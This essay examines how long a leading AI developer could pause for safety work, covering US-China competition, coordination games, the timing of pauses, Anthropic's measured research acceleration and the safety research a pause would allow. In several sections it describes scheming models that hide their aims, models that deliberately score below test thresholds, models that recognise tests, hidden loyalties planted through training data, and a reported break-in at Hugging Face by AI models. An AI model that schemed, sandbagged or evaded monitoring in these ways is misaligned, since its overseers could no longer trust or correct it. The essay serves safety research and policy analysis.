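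Anthropic believes the US lead over China could grow to 12–24 months by 2028 if the United States closed both routes. That would allow a buffer of about a year, considering only competition from China. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, and its forecast assumes that enforcement will work much better than before. The company also argues that finding better algorithms takes a great many experiments, which need chips too. This is a reasonable answer to people who expect shortages to push Chinese researchers into cleverer methods.

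A company that learns mainly by distillation, or copying from another company's model, will find it hard to pass that model. If the leader stops releasing better models, the copier soon runs out of new material. A leader that pauses therefore loses less ground to a rival that depends on copying than to one with strong research of its own. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspects that something like this was behind the new interest in slowing down. The reader thinks the American companies worried less about Chinese companies catching up because they had made distillation harder and AI was speeding up their own research.

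Theft of the model's weights is much worse for the leader. A thief can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to use the model, so theft can erase a six-month lead in a day. If this happens during a pause, the thief continues development while the leader is stopped. A developer that plans to hold a very powerful model for months while doing safety work therefore needs good security before the pause begins. Anthropic gave this as one reason for delaying its next training run.

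### Plans for different levels of political will

How much time safety researchers get also depends on who is willing to slow down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate internationally | about 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
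| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | almost none |

A fifth plan, Plan E, is for a world in which hardly anyone makes an effort, and the main task is to create some political will. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk rise from Plan A to Plan E.

In plan C, the company spends its lead of two to nine months on reducing misalignment and aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems. In plan D, the company doesn't slow down, but a small team gets a limited share of the computers. The team tries to get as much safety research as it can from the AI systems before a handoff that it can only hope is safe. Most proposals for a safety buffer of months belong under plan C, although a buffer of a full year would need help from a government.

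The step from plan C to plan B is large because a government can hold back all the companies in its country at once, so the lead that matters is the one over China, not the one over a domestic competitor. But Amodei puts that lead at 6–12 months at most in ordinary times, and plan B needs one to three years. Unless export controls begin to work as well as Anthropic hopes, the US government would have to slow China down some other way or settle for the bottom of that one-to-three-year range.

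*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes what the longest delay on the scale might look like. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, the same ten years that Greenblatt allots. The group recommends this delay but does not predict it. One reader doubted that it was politically feasible, because leaders in Washington would have to accept by 2028 that AI and relations with China are a single problem, and most politicians treat them as two. The same reader thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies first.

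Greenblatt weighed how likely each level of will is and concluded that people should work mainly on plans C and D. On that view, the months of delay in plan C deserve careful planning, even from people who would much prefer ten years.

### The argument about China

The most common reason for keeping any pause short is that an authoritarian state might otherwise build transformative AI first. Amodei gives this reason for rejecting a general halt. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the Trump administration "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China".

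Anthropic argues in its May paper that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that those people can refuse. AI could do the same work without them, on a far larger scale. A state with the best models could also put new military abilities into use within weeks and speed up its research on chips, materials and biotechnology. Anthropic also argues that if China led, its government would have a great deal of influence over the rules for AI everywhere.

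Another part of the argument is that a pause by a careful company could make the world less safe if Chinese developers took the lead. According to Anthropic, only three of the thirteen top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government center found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common trick for getting around safeguards was used, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures mostly concern misuse. They are little help in judging which country's models would be more likely to develop aims of their own, and the models that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company.

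The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that talk of an arms race is a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government support and makes the present course look inevitable. That is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims about China carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Carlsmith, who favors restraint, thinks people worried about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help dictatorships, and he doubts that anyone can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

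Even if the argument is right, it sets a limit on the length of a pause and does not rule one out. With a nine-month lead over China, American companies could all stop for five months and still be ahead. Amodei seems to agree. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sums up his reply, the United States is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, and agrees with him on this.)

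Anthropic's May paper, however, describes other uses for the lead. It says a lead of one or two years would deter attack, give democracies leverage over Beijing, and give them time to write the rules for AI. A country that uses most of its lead on a pause will have much less left for deterrence and bargaining.

### Whether rivals could slow down together

If the follower pauses too, the leader keeps nearly all of its lead. An agreement between rivals could therefore allow a much longer pause than any company could take alone without being overtaken, but they may not have reason to keep the agreement.

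Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like everyone to slow down but fears that the others would take advantage if it slowed down first. Money adds to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

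Carlsmith argues that the game may be easier than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It may instead be a "stag hunt", in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, superintelligence brings a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. If the rival is waiting, racing lets you shape the world on your own terms but raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points.

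Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a world on the rival's terms would be. Let a world on your own terms be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world on the rival's terms v, and suppose that if both countries wait, the result is worth the average of the two good outcomes, (1 + v)/2. Racing against a rival that waits is then worth 0.5, and waiting with it is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Waiting is better when

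0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5, or v > 1/9 ≈ 0.11.

With Carlsmith's numbers, only someone who thinks life under the rival's system is nearly as bad as extinction should race against a rival that has stopped. For that person, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, people could agree on every probability and still disagree about pausing because they assign different values to v, although disagreements about pausing often seem to be about the risk of misalignment.

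The model also assumes that both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a government which thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense will race no matter what and won't want an agreement.

In a stag hunt, expectations matter as much as interests. If American officials assume that China will race, they will race too, and this will confirm Chinese officials' own suspicions. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers treat the competition as zero-sum because they believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins. China might not stop even if the United States did, but the present race is weak evidence of what China would do under a credible agreement, because nobody has offered one.

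A company or country that stopped alone would give its rivals evidence that statements cannot provide. Irving made a similar point about companies when he argued that one stop would make the next easier. The September episode modestly supports this. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with Amodei within a day of his first essay on pacing. But agreeing required little of them. Stopping work on a model that could have earned billions of dollars would be much more convincing because of the lost revenue, which also makes it much less likely.

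The extra time an agreement could provide depends on whether each side can check on the other. Carlsmith expects a large group of countries could control advanced chips well enough to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, because only a handful of companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. Research on better algorithms is much harder to police. A long agreement also needs a way to approve new systems, and inspectors who evaluate an American model might pass its secrets to China. A joint pause of a few months avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to approve a new system until the pause ends and algorithms have less time to improve.

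Rival companies within one country face a different obstacle, the law. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to train no new models for three months would look a lot like such an agreement, even if their reasons were good.

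One way around this is for each company to make its own promise. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses such a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt "common limits" on the capability of its models and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a given milestone. Pachocki suggests using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a freshly pretrained model predicts text, along with other measurements. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in reply, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable. It could also withdraw its promise without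 the other companies' agreement, most likely when a rival gets ahead.

A law that applied to every company in the country would deal with both problems. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such a law, at least compared with an international agreement. Governments already require proof of safety for aircraft and nuclear plants, and a regulator can approve a company's next step without making it share its secrets with competitors. The companies could then use their common lead over China, which is several months by most measurements, to allow for a delay, instead of relying on a lead over one another that may not exist.

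### Letting rivals overtake

A developer can also stop for as long as it thinks necessary and accept that others will pass it. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race and lists several motives for it. The developer may think the danger of continuing is too high, or refuse to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It may hope to take some pressure off its competitors, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. It could still publish safety research, and would have more staff and computers for it than before.

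The usual objection to dropping out of the race is that the remaining companies may be less careful. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post who discussed distillation gives an example. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if your company builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. Dropping out then looks like a bad bet unless your research and example raise the other company's chances by more than 20 percentage points. A leading company with good safety methods that are easy to copy might manage this, but a company that has just taken the lead may not want its advice.

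The example depends on the company's belief that its own AI will be safer than a competitor's. Carlsmith mentions this belief as one of the things that keep everybody racing, and the companies cannot all be right about it.

It also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. Suppose instead that both companies build one, that a failure of either would be fatal, and that the failures are independent. The chance that both go well is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If the safer company drops out, the chance of a good outcome rises to 60%, because only one dangerous system is built. Staying in the race would lower the overall risk only if the safer company, once ahead, could stop the other from building its system or help make it safe.

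## When the buffer should begin

A company can use a six-month lead only once, so the timing of its pause matters a great deal. If it pauses early, its models are fairly safe to use but can't do much of the safety research. If it pauses late, they can do far more of it, but a misaligned model will also be better at sabotaging the research or training its successor to share its aims. Bostrom's models leave out this danger.

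### How much research a point of risk buys

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, used invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between research speed and risk in a short post on the forum LessWrong. Kwa assumes that AI will do most of the safety research during a pause. The more a model speeds up the research, the higher the chance that using it leads to an existential catastrophe. Dividing the speed-up by the yearly risk gives the amount of research done per percentage point of risk, measured in years of work at the old speed.

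| Speed of research | Risk per year of use | Research per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 50 years |
| 20 times | 1% | 20 years |
| 40 times | 5% | 8 years |

The weakest model yields by far the most research per point of risk. The strongest model compares even less favorably if you count only what each upgrade adds. Going from 20 times to 40 times adds 20 years of research per year and four points of risk, or five years per point.

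But a company with rivals close behind may not have time for the bargain. Forty years' worth of research would take four years with the weakest model and one year with the strongest. To see how much this matters, suppose that the chance of catastrophe after the pause starts at 20% and halves with every ten years' worth of safety research. The total chance of catastrophe, during the pause or after it, is then:

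| Length of pause | 10 times, 0.2% a year | 20 times, 1% a year | 40 times, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.2% | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 year | 10.2% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| 2 years | 5.4% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| 5 years | 1.6% | 4.9% | 22.6% |

The company does best with the most dangerous model if it has six months, and with the safest if it has five years. A short buffer is therefore a reason to start it late, and anyone who could get a longer one should start it sooner, with weaker AI. The halving rate, like Kwa's figures, is invented. If safety research brought diminishing returns, as Bostrom expects, the extra work from the strongest model would be worth less, which would favor weaker models.

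Kwa doesn't think the trade-off is fixed. Training data made specifically for alignment research might double a model's usefulness without making it less aligned. Kwa also thinks safety research could go more than ten times faster under good management than under bad, partly because good managers would choose the right model to work with, which may not be the newest. Kwa would rather have a one-year pause run by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, than a three-year pause run by the average head of an AI company.

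One reader doubted that there is any safe region to work in. The reader's best guess was that an AI that could even double the speed of the most important safety research would already be dangerous, so a company would have to stop before getting much help. Kwa replied that models were improving at programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or better at covert sabotage, so misalignment and sabotage ability would both have to jump suddenly for the reader to be right. Kwa would reconsider if models stopped improving in research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, while their misbehavior became more frequent or more serious. The exchange came before the Hugging Face break-in, which was certainly more serious than earlier misbehavior but meets only part of Kwa's condition.

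### The four phases of the AI 2040 roadmap

The most detailed plan for choosing when to begin the buffer is an alignment roadmap that Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote as a supplement to the *AI 2040* scenario. They call it a very rough draft. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors explains that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the scenario does. The roadmap is written for Greenblatt's plan C but allows for a lead of 1 to 12 months. Greenblatt and Larsen think that, even with the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

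The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI speeds up the labor of AI research more than threefold or can do nearly the whole job of a fairly senior research engineer. This threshold is called "initial transformative AI", although it is a lower bar than doing most remote work. Until then, models are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

During the mitigation phase, the company keeps making its models more capable while it builds safeguards and learns to get good safety work out of them. By this time a model might be scheming, which means hiding its real aims and working against its developers, and be good enough at it to cause serious trouble. The models should also be very useful. Greenblatt expects them to make safety research about three times faster on average while their effect on AI research in general grows from 3 to 15 times. Safety gains less because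 so much of the work is conceptual and hard to check. In one version of this estimate,

safety speed-up = (general speed-up)^0.6,

so a 15-fold speed-up of AI research brings only a fivefold speed-up of safety research. By the same formula, a company that wants the tenfold help of Kwa's weakest model would need AI that speeds up AI research about 46 times. Waiting for better help with safety therefore means building systems that could improve themselves very quickly if anyone let them.

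The pause begins when the company stops raising the general capability of its models, and it uses up most of the company's lead. It ends at the handoff, which begins the last phase. The company keeps the rest of its lead in reserve for the handoff.

### The default stopping point

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally start the pause at the lowest level of general capability at which AI could take over AI research and safety work if it were also aligned. They call this level "Min-H", short for minimum handoff. Because Min-H is defined by capability alone, a company can reach it with a model it has no reason to trust. Most of the work during the pause is making such a model trustworthy and improving the particular skills it lacks.

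Greenblatt and Larsen argue for stopping there because every gain in capability up to that level makes AI a better safety researcher, while further gains make it more dangerous and aren't needed for the handoff. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly recommends deferring to AI that is only slightly more capable than it needs to be to automate safety research and strategy. The argument works only if the danger before that level is fairly small compared with the danger after it. Greenblatt and Larsen seem to assume this without saying so, but the assumption is false if Kwa's reader is right.

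The default stopping point also doesn't correspond to any fixed speed of research. If models stay poor at conceptual work that is hard to check, they may speed up ordinary AI research enormously before they can take over safety research. In that case, a company that waited for the default stopping point would first go through a long and dangerous period.

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause earlier in some cases. If the company's safeguards would stop working before its models reach the default level, another natural place to pause is just before the models become too capable to control. They are reluctant to do this in plan C, though, and would accept some risk of losing control early on to have more months at the level where the handoff can be prepared. A company with an unusually large lead could pause twice, once on the way to the default level and again when its models reach it.

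Bad security can be another, less obvious reason to slow down early. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, a slowdown uses up almost none of the American lead, much as it would against rivals that depend on distillation. The American companies could then slow to the pace China would have kept without the thefts. They might never fully stop, or might stop only once they reached the default level.

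A company may also have reasons to continue past this point. Building stronger models makes sense if the current models' ability limits safety research and the company can still control the stronger ones. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that this will happen, because they expect human understanding to be the limit, so that researchers would have to hold a smarter model back until they had checked its work. A company might also continue if it had a very reliable way of preventing scheming in stronger models, or if it planned something other than a handoff and needed more capable AI for it. In plan D, the safety team has no say over when to stop, and it may have to wait for a stronger model because it will have too little time to prepare a handoff with a weaker one.

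They don't expect companies to make these choices well. They guess that a typical company will go past the level without stopping and never decide on a handoff. People will just become too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing.

### Noticing the threshold

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who has written a good deal about AI risk, described the plan in its simplest form. A company months ahead of its competitors puts its money, best people and AI systems into safety research, and publishes its findings for everyone to use. A reader liked the example but asked how the company would know when to switch, after years of putting capability first to stay ahead. The reader also worried that every company would consider itself the careful one and treat the plan as permission to keep going. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He answered that people who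 think about the risks all the time ought to be able to make a reasonable decision, but that in practice much of the work to raise the odds of a pause has to be done earlier, including work on safety standards.

One such standard is a pause triggered by evaluations, or "conditional pause", which AI safety researchers discussed in 2023 as an alternative to the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for. Regulators would choose a set of tests and a score, with some margin for error. A developer whose model reached the score would have to stop increasing capability until it could show that the danger would not arise. For example, the tests might measure whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, and the pause might begin once it can do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability.

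A rule like this has some political advantages. Nobody has to give up anything on the day it passes, and many people who would oppose stopping now can agree not to build a system that tests show to be very dangerous. A failed test is also evidence of danger, so people may be willing to pause for longer. On the other hand, companies can game a complicated rule more easily than a simple one. Governments may also need years to agree on it, which is a reason to settle on the tests well before anybody expects a model to reach the score.

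However, tests of self-copying measure danger, while the roadmap's stopping point depends on whether AI could do the company's research. AI may gain these two abilities years apart or in the same month. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that companies also track the pace of their software progress, because AI may begin to speed up that progress just when dangerous capabilities appear and older alignment methods stop working.

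Anthropic has a threshold of roughly this kind, and its experience in 2026 is the best available test of whether a developer can tell where it stands relative to one. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy describes progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above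 two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. A company preparing to sell shares has some reason to say that it hasn't yet crossed the threshold, although it is hard to tell whether it has when the estimate is this close.

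The estimate is also very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was ambiguous anyway.

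Converting these figures into the roadmap's terms adds more uncertainty. The roadmap measures how much faster the researchers work, and they must work much more than twice as fast before models improve twice as fast. Some of the improvement comes from adding computing power, so Cotra estimates that better methods must arrive 2–3 times as quickly to double the overall rate. Finding those methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the people must work 2² to 3², or 4–9, times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about 10, with a wide margin of error.

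Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, 12, in informal reports, but this is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and calibrated answers are hard to give. If Cotra is anywhere near right, Anthropic passed the roadmap's threefold mark some time ago and is well into the mitigation phase. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3, and at that rate the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of only 2–2.5 before the adjustment for harder ideas.

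Forecasters also failed to predict the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump in the spring. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. An outside regulator without access to those models would have set off any trigger late or not at all.

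### Why the measurements are getting worse

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Once models can do nearly all the tasks in a test, it can't show how much they have improved. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so METR has had to keep building longer ones. Timing people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and models have improved by the time the results are in.

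Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes tasks whose answers no computer can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more informative than the longer time horizons for deciding when a buffer should begin, because the roadmap's stopping point requires AI that can do this sort of work. They suggest that models had not reached that point by November 2026. However, they are based on the judgment of a few experts, which is a poor trigger for a rule that could cost a company billions of dollars.

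A scheming model could deliberately score just below the threshold if it expected a higher score to start a pause. Developers therefore have to look at what models achieve in everyday research as well as in tests, because a model that hides its ability in research also loses much of its usefulness.

### What a late start costs

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of its nearest rival but notices two months late that it has reached the threshold. It is still six months ahead because it kept working during those two months, but the rival will now reach the threshold four months after the pause begins instead of six. The company had six months as the only one with such a system, and it spent two of them on capability before pausing. If it had noticed six months late, the rival would have reached the threshold on the day the pause began.

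Overshooting also leaves the company with a more dangerous model than it meant to study. In Kwa's example, going one model too far raises the yearly risk from 1% to 5%. The company can go back to the older model for its research, but the newer one still exists, and somebody may steal it or be tempted to use it. In either case, the company needs ways to contain systems it does not trust.

The delay could be longer than two months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, after eleven weeks of unusually good access. At twice the old pace, 113 days brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. The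 early warning threshold comes well before the roadmap's stopping point, so this delay did not use up a buffer. The same delay at the stopping point would use up all of a three-month lead and more than half of a six-month one.

There may be little time to improve on this. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating it by the end of that year.

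A company that can't measure faster can set its trigger lower. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If a company needs four months to confirm a result, its trigger should go off when models can do tasks half as long as those it is worried about. This will sometimes start the buffer too early, but that is usually less harmful than starting it too late, because a company can end an unnecessary pause and keep the rest of its lead. However, a company that has paused twice unnecessarily will find it harder to persuade its staff and investors to pause a third time.

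## What safety work could be done in a few months

A company will find it easier to persuade its staff and investors to accept a pause if it has useful work ready to start on the first day. The fullest list of such work is the *AI 2040* roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen. Two plans from Anthropic overlap with it. One is a checklist of goals by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the company, and the other is *Putting up Bumpers* (2025).

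These plans aim to use the pause to produce AI systems about as capable as human experts and trustworthy enough to do safety research largely by themselves. Those systems would then work on making superintelligence safe, which none of the plans depends on achieving during the pause. The plans differ in how much misalignment they can tolerate at that stage. Bowman would accept a little, because people would not yet trust the systems with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behavior before it became a global catastrophe. Greenblatt and Larsen need a higher standard because their pause ends with a handoff, which gives AI those decisions.

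Bowman also expects most of the work to happen before transformative AI exists, so a company that starts the checklist only at the threshold is already late. Throughout the pause, the company has to contain and monitor any model it does not yet trust.

### Studying deliberately misaligned models

A scheming model will try to avoid detection, so researchers can't count on having one to study. As a substitute, they train or instruct an ordinary model to be misaligned in a known way, then test methods for detecting and removing the flaw. If this goes well, they end up with methods that work and some idea of which kinds of training cause misalignment.

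The closest substitute is a model that has started scheming on its own, perhaps in training that researchers designed to make this more likely. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess is that such models will provide about half the value of this work, but they are hard to produce and catch. It is much easier to train a model to act as researchers imagine a schemer would, but the results may hardly carry over to real schemers, and Greenblatt guesses that this approach will provide only a sixth of the value. The remaining third would come from looser analogies, such as a model researchers have studied that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that it is talking to a conservative. This model changes its behavior to suit its audience, though it isn't scheming, and researchers can make many different models of this sort.

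Natural language autoencoders are a recent example of what this work can produce. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, called an activation, that a human reader can't interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

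They then tested the tool on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents had to investigate the model from start to finish. Those with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The tool's training rewards descriptions only for helping the reconstruction, not for being true, so the team checked these findings by other methods.

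Anthropic proposes testing whether a whole set of detection methods is good enough. A group of researchers who know every method would try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them and then does something harmful in a simulated setting. If they succeed, the methods need work, but failure would be limited evidence that the methods are good enough, because the researchers would have tried only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

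### Building behavioral tests and holding some back

The next task is to find out how a model behaves on work that nobody can check. The usual method is to test the model on problems whose answers people know and the model does not. Experts supply the problems and judge the model's answers, which gives the company an estimate of how far it can trust the model on similar problems whose answers nobody knows.

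Redwood Research suggests testing models against unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two nonprofits that work on AI risk, have unreleased conceptual work, so researchers could see whether a model reproduces or improves on it. Researchers could also train a model only on older documents and ask it to rediscover what came later. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest giving a model the knowledge available in 2005, asking it for ideas about AI strategy, and seeing which ideas still look sensible in hindsight. They also mention having AI design rockets without test flights and then checking whether the rockets fly.

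A company that trains its models to do well on safety tests has to hold some tests back, preferably of a different kind from those it trains on. If scores rise on the tests used in training but stay flat on the others, the model has learned little beyond how to pass the training tests. Researchers can also weaken their own supervision on purpose, by training one model with careful human checking and another with hasty checking, then comparing the two on difficult tasks. If the second behaves much worse, good behavior depends heavily on supervision and will probably break down on work too hard for anyone to supervise.

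The length of a trial run is also a problem, because AI systems may work for months after a handoff. Redwood Research thinks a trial could last a fifth as long as the period it stands in for. A trial for a five-month period would take one month, in which systems working at 50 times human speed would do about four years' worth of work. People would then have to judge that work, which might take many months or even years on messy conceptual projects, where checking work is about as hard as doing it.

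All of these tests assume that the model isn't scheming. A scheming model that can recognize a test will behave well in it, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that models can recognize tests without stating this in their output. How far the test results can be trusted therefore depends on earlier work on misaligned models.

### Repairing and retraining

Anthropic's bumpers plan describes a repeated procedure for finding and fixing misalignment. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further to be helpful and honest. They audit it several times along the way, using many methods at once. If they see a sign of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause by reading training logs, inspecting the data and testing copies of the model saved at different points. They then go back to a copy from before the problem began, change the training and try again. They stop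 when the audits find nothing, or when the attempts keep failing in the same way and they clearly need another plan.

A small version of this happened with Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions of the model were cheating on programming tasks, and Anthropic's developers adjusted the fine-tuning to address this. The fix was only partial, but it shows that finding a problem and adjusting the training can work without a deep theory of why the model cheated.

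Anthropic admits that the loop selects for models that pass the audits, including any that are misaligned and good at hiding it, because it discards models that fail and keeps going until one passes. Suppose, for illustration, that the audits miss one misaligned model in twenty and never reject a good one, and that the attempts are independent. If a share q of attempts produces a misaligned model, the probability that the first model to pass is misaligned is 0.05q / (0.05q + 1 − q).

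| Share of attempts that go wrong | Average attempts until a model passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 17 | 83% |

The audits are equally good in every row, but the rows differ in how hard it is to align a model, which nobody knows. The number of failed attempts is evidence of that difficulty, so a company that needed seventeen attempts should be very suspicious of the last one. Real attempts are not independent, because developers learn from each failure, and this may improve the odds. Anthropic thinks a company with many excellent and varied methods could perhaps run the loop thousands of times without spoiling them, whereas one with only two or three might spoil theirs after a handful of rounds.

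When a model's behavior looks like scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen are wary of training it away without first looking for the cause, because the training may mostly teach the model not to get caught. They would consider it if the company has several other ways of detecting the same problem, or is in such a hurry that a small improvement is better than none. Before training the model, they would keep records good enough to convince outsiders, including rival companies and governments, that the incident was real.

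### Securing the weights

Security work during a buffer has two aims. The better-known is to stop thieves from copying the weights. The other is to stop anyone from tampering with training, for instance by secretly adding data that gives the model a hidden loyalty. After a handoff, a hidden loyalty could be worse than a theft, because the company would be trusting the model's judgment on nearly everything.

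If the company commits engineers and money and accepts a good deal of inconvenience, it should end up with data centers and working practices that keep out a capable attacker. It can test this by having friendly hackers try to break in, with help from its own best model, and asking outsiders to inspect the results.

People disagree about how good the security has to be. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, rates security on a five-level scale. The fourth level withstands routine attacks by governments, and the fifth also withstands their highest-priority operations. Bowman planned to withstand all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and thought this was about as much as Anthropic could manage without badly disrupting its research. One critic replied that a model able to speed up AI research more than fivefold would be among the most valuable things in the world to steal,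 so it would need the fifth level immediately and something stronger within about a year.

A few months are not enough to put all the fifth-level security measures in place. One safety researcher, planning for a company that would accept a delay of at most three months, thought this was probably impossible even within two or three years. During a short pause, a company can cut the number of people with access to the model weights, watch for unusual transfers and fix flaws that its models find. It can do much less to protect its methods, because employees who leave remember them and can often explain them in a few sentences.

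### Using AI to buy more time

A company in a short pause can also use its AI systems to make the pause longer. For example, if it persuaded the US government to hold back its rivals, it could move from Greenblatt's plan C to plan B. Greenblatt and Larsen treat extending the pause as an important task throughout.

Part of the work is producing evidence to persuade people, such as demonstrations of what the new systems can do and how they go wrong. Another part is building tools that let rivals check on each other. AI could design chips that record how their owners use them, or search for hidden data centers. It could also inspect a company's secret training records and report only whether the company has kept to the agreement, which would help with the worry that foreign inspectors might steal the company's methods.

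Some of the checking needs no new technology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China could tell the few companies that make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they comply. Most existing chips are in data centers the size of small cities, and inspectors could trace others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all existing chips this way.

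Such tools are fairly easy to test, because one team can hide a training run and another can look for it. AI does best where somebody can check the result, so it is well suited to developing them. But even with a finished design, chip factories need time to change what they make and governments need time to negotiate an agreement. A company's having better AI doesn't speed up either by much. Greenblatt and Larsen also suspect that AI will become very useful for many of these jobs only well after it first speeds up research.

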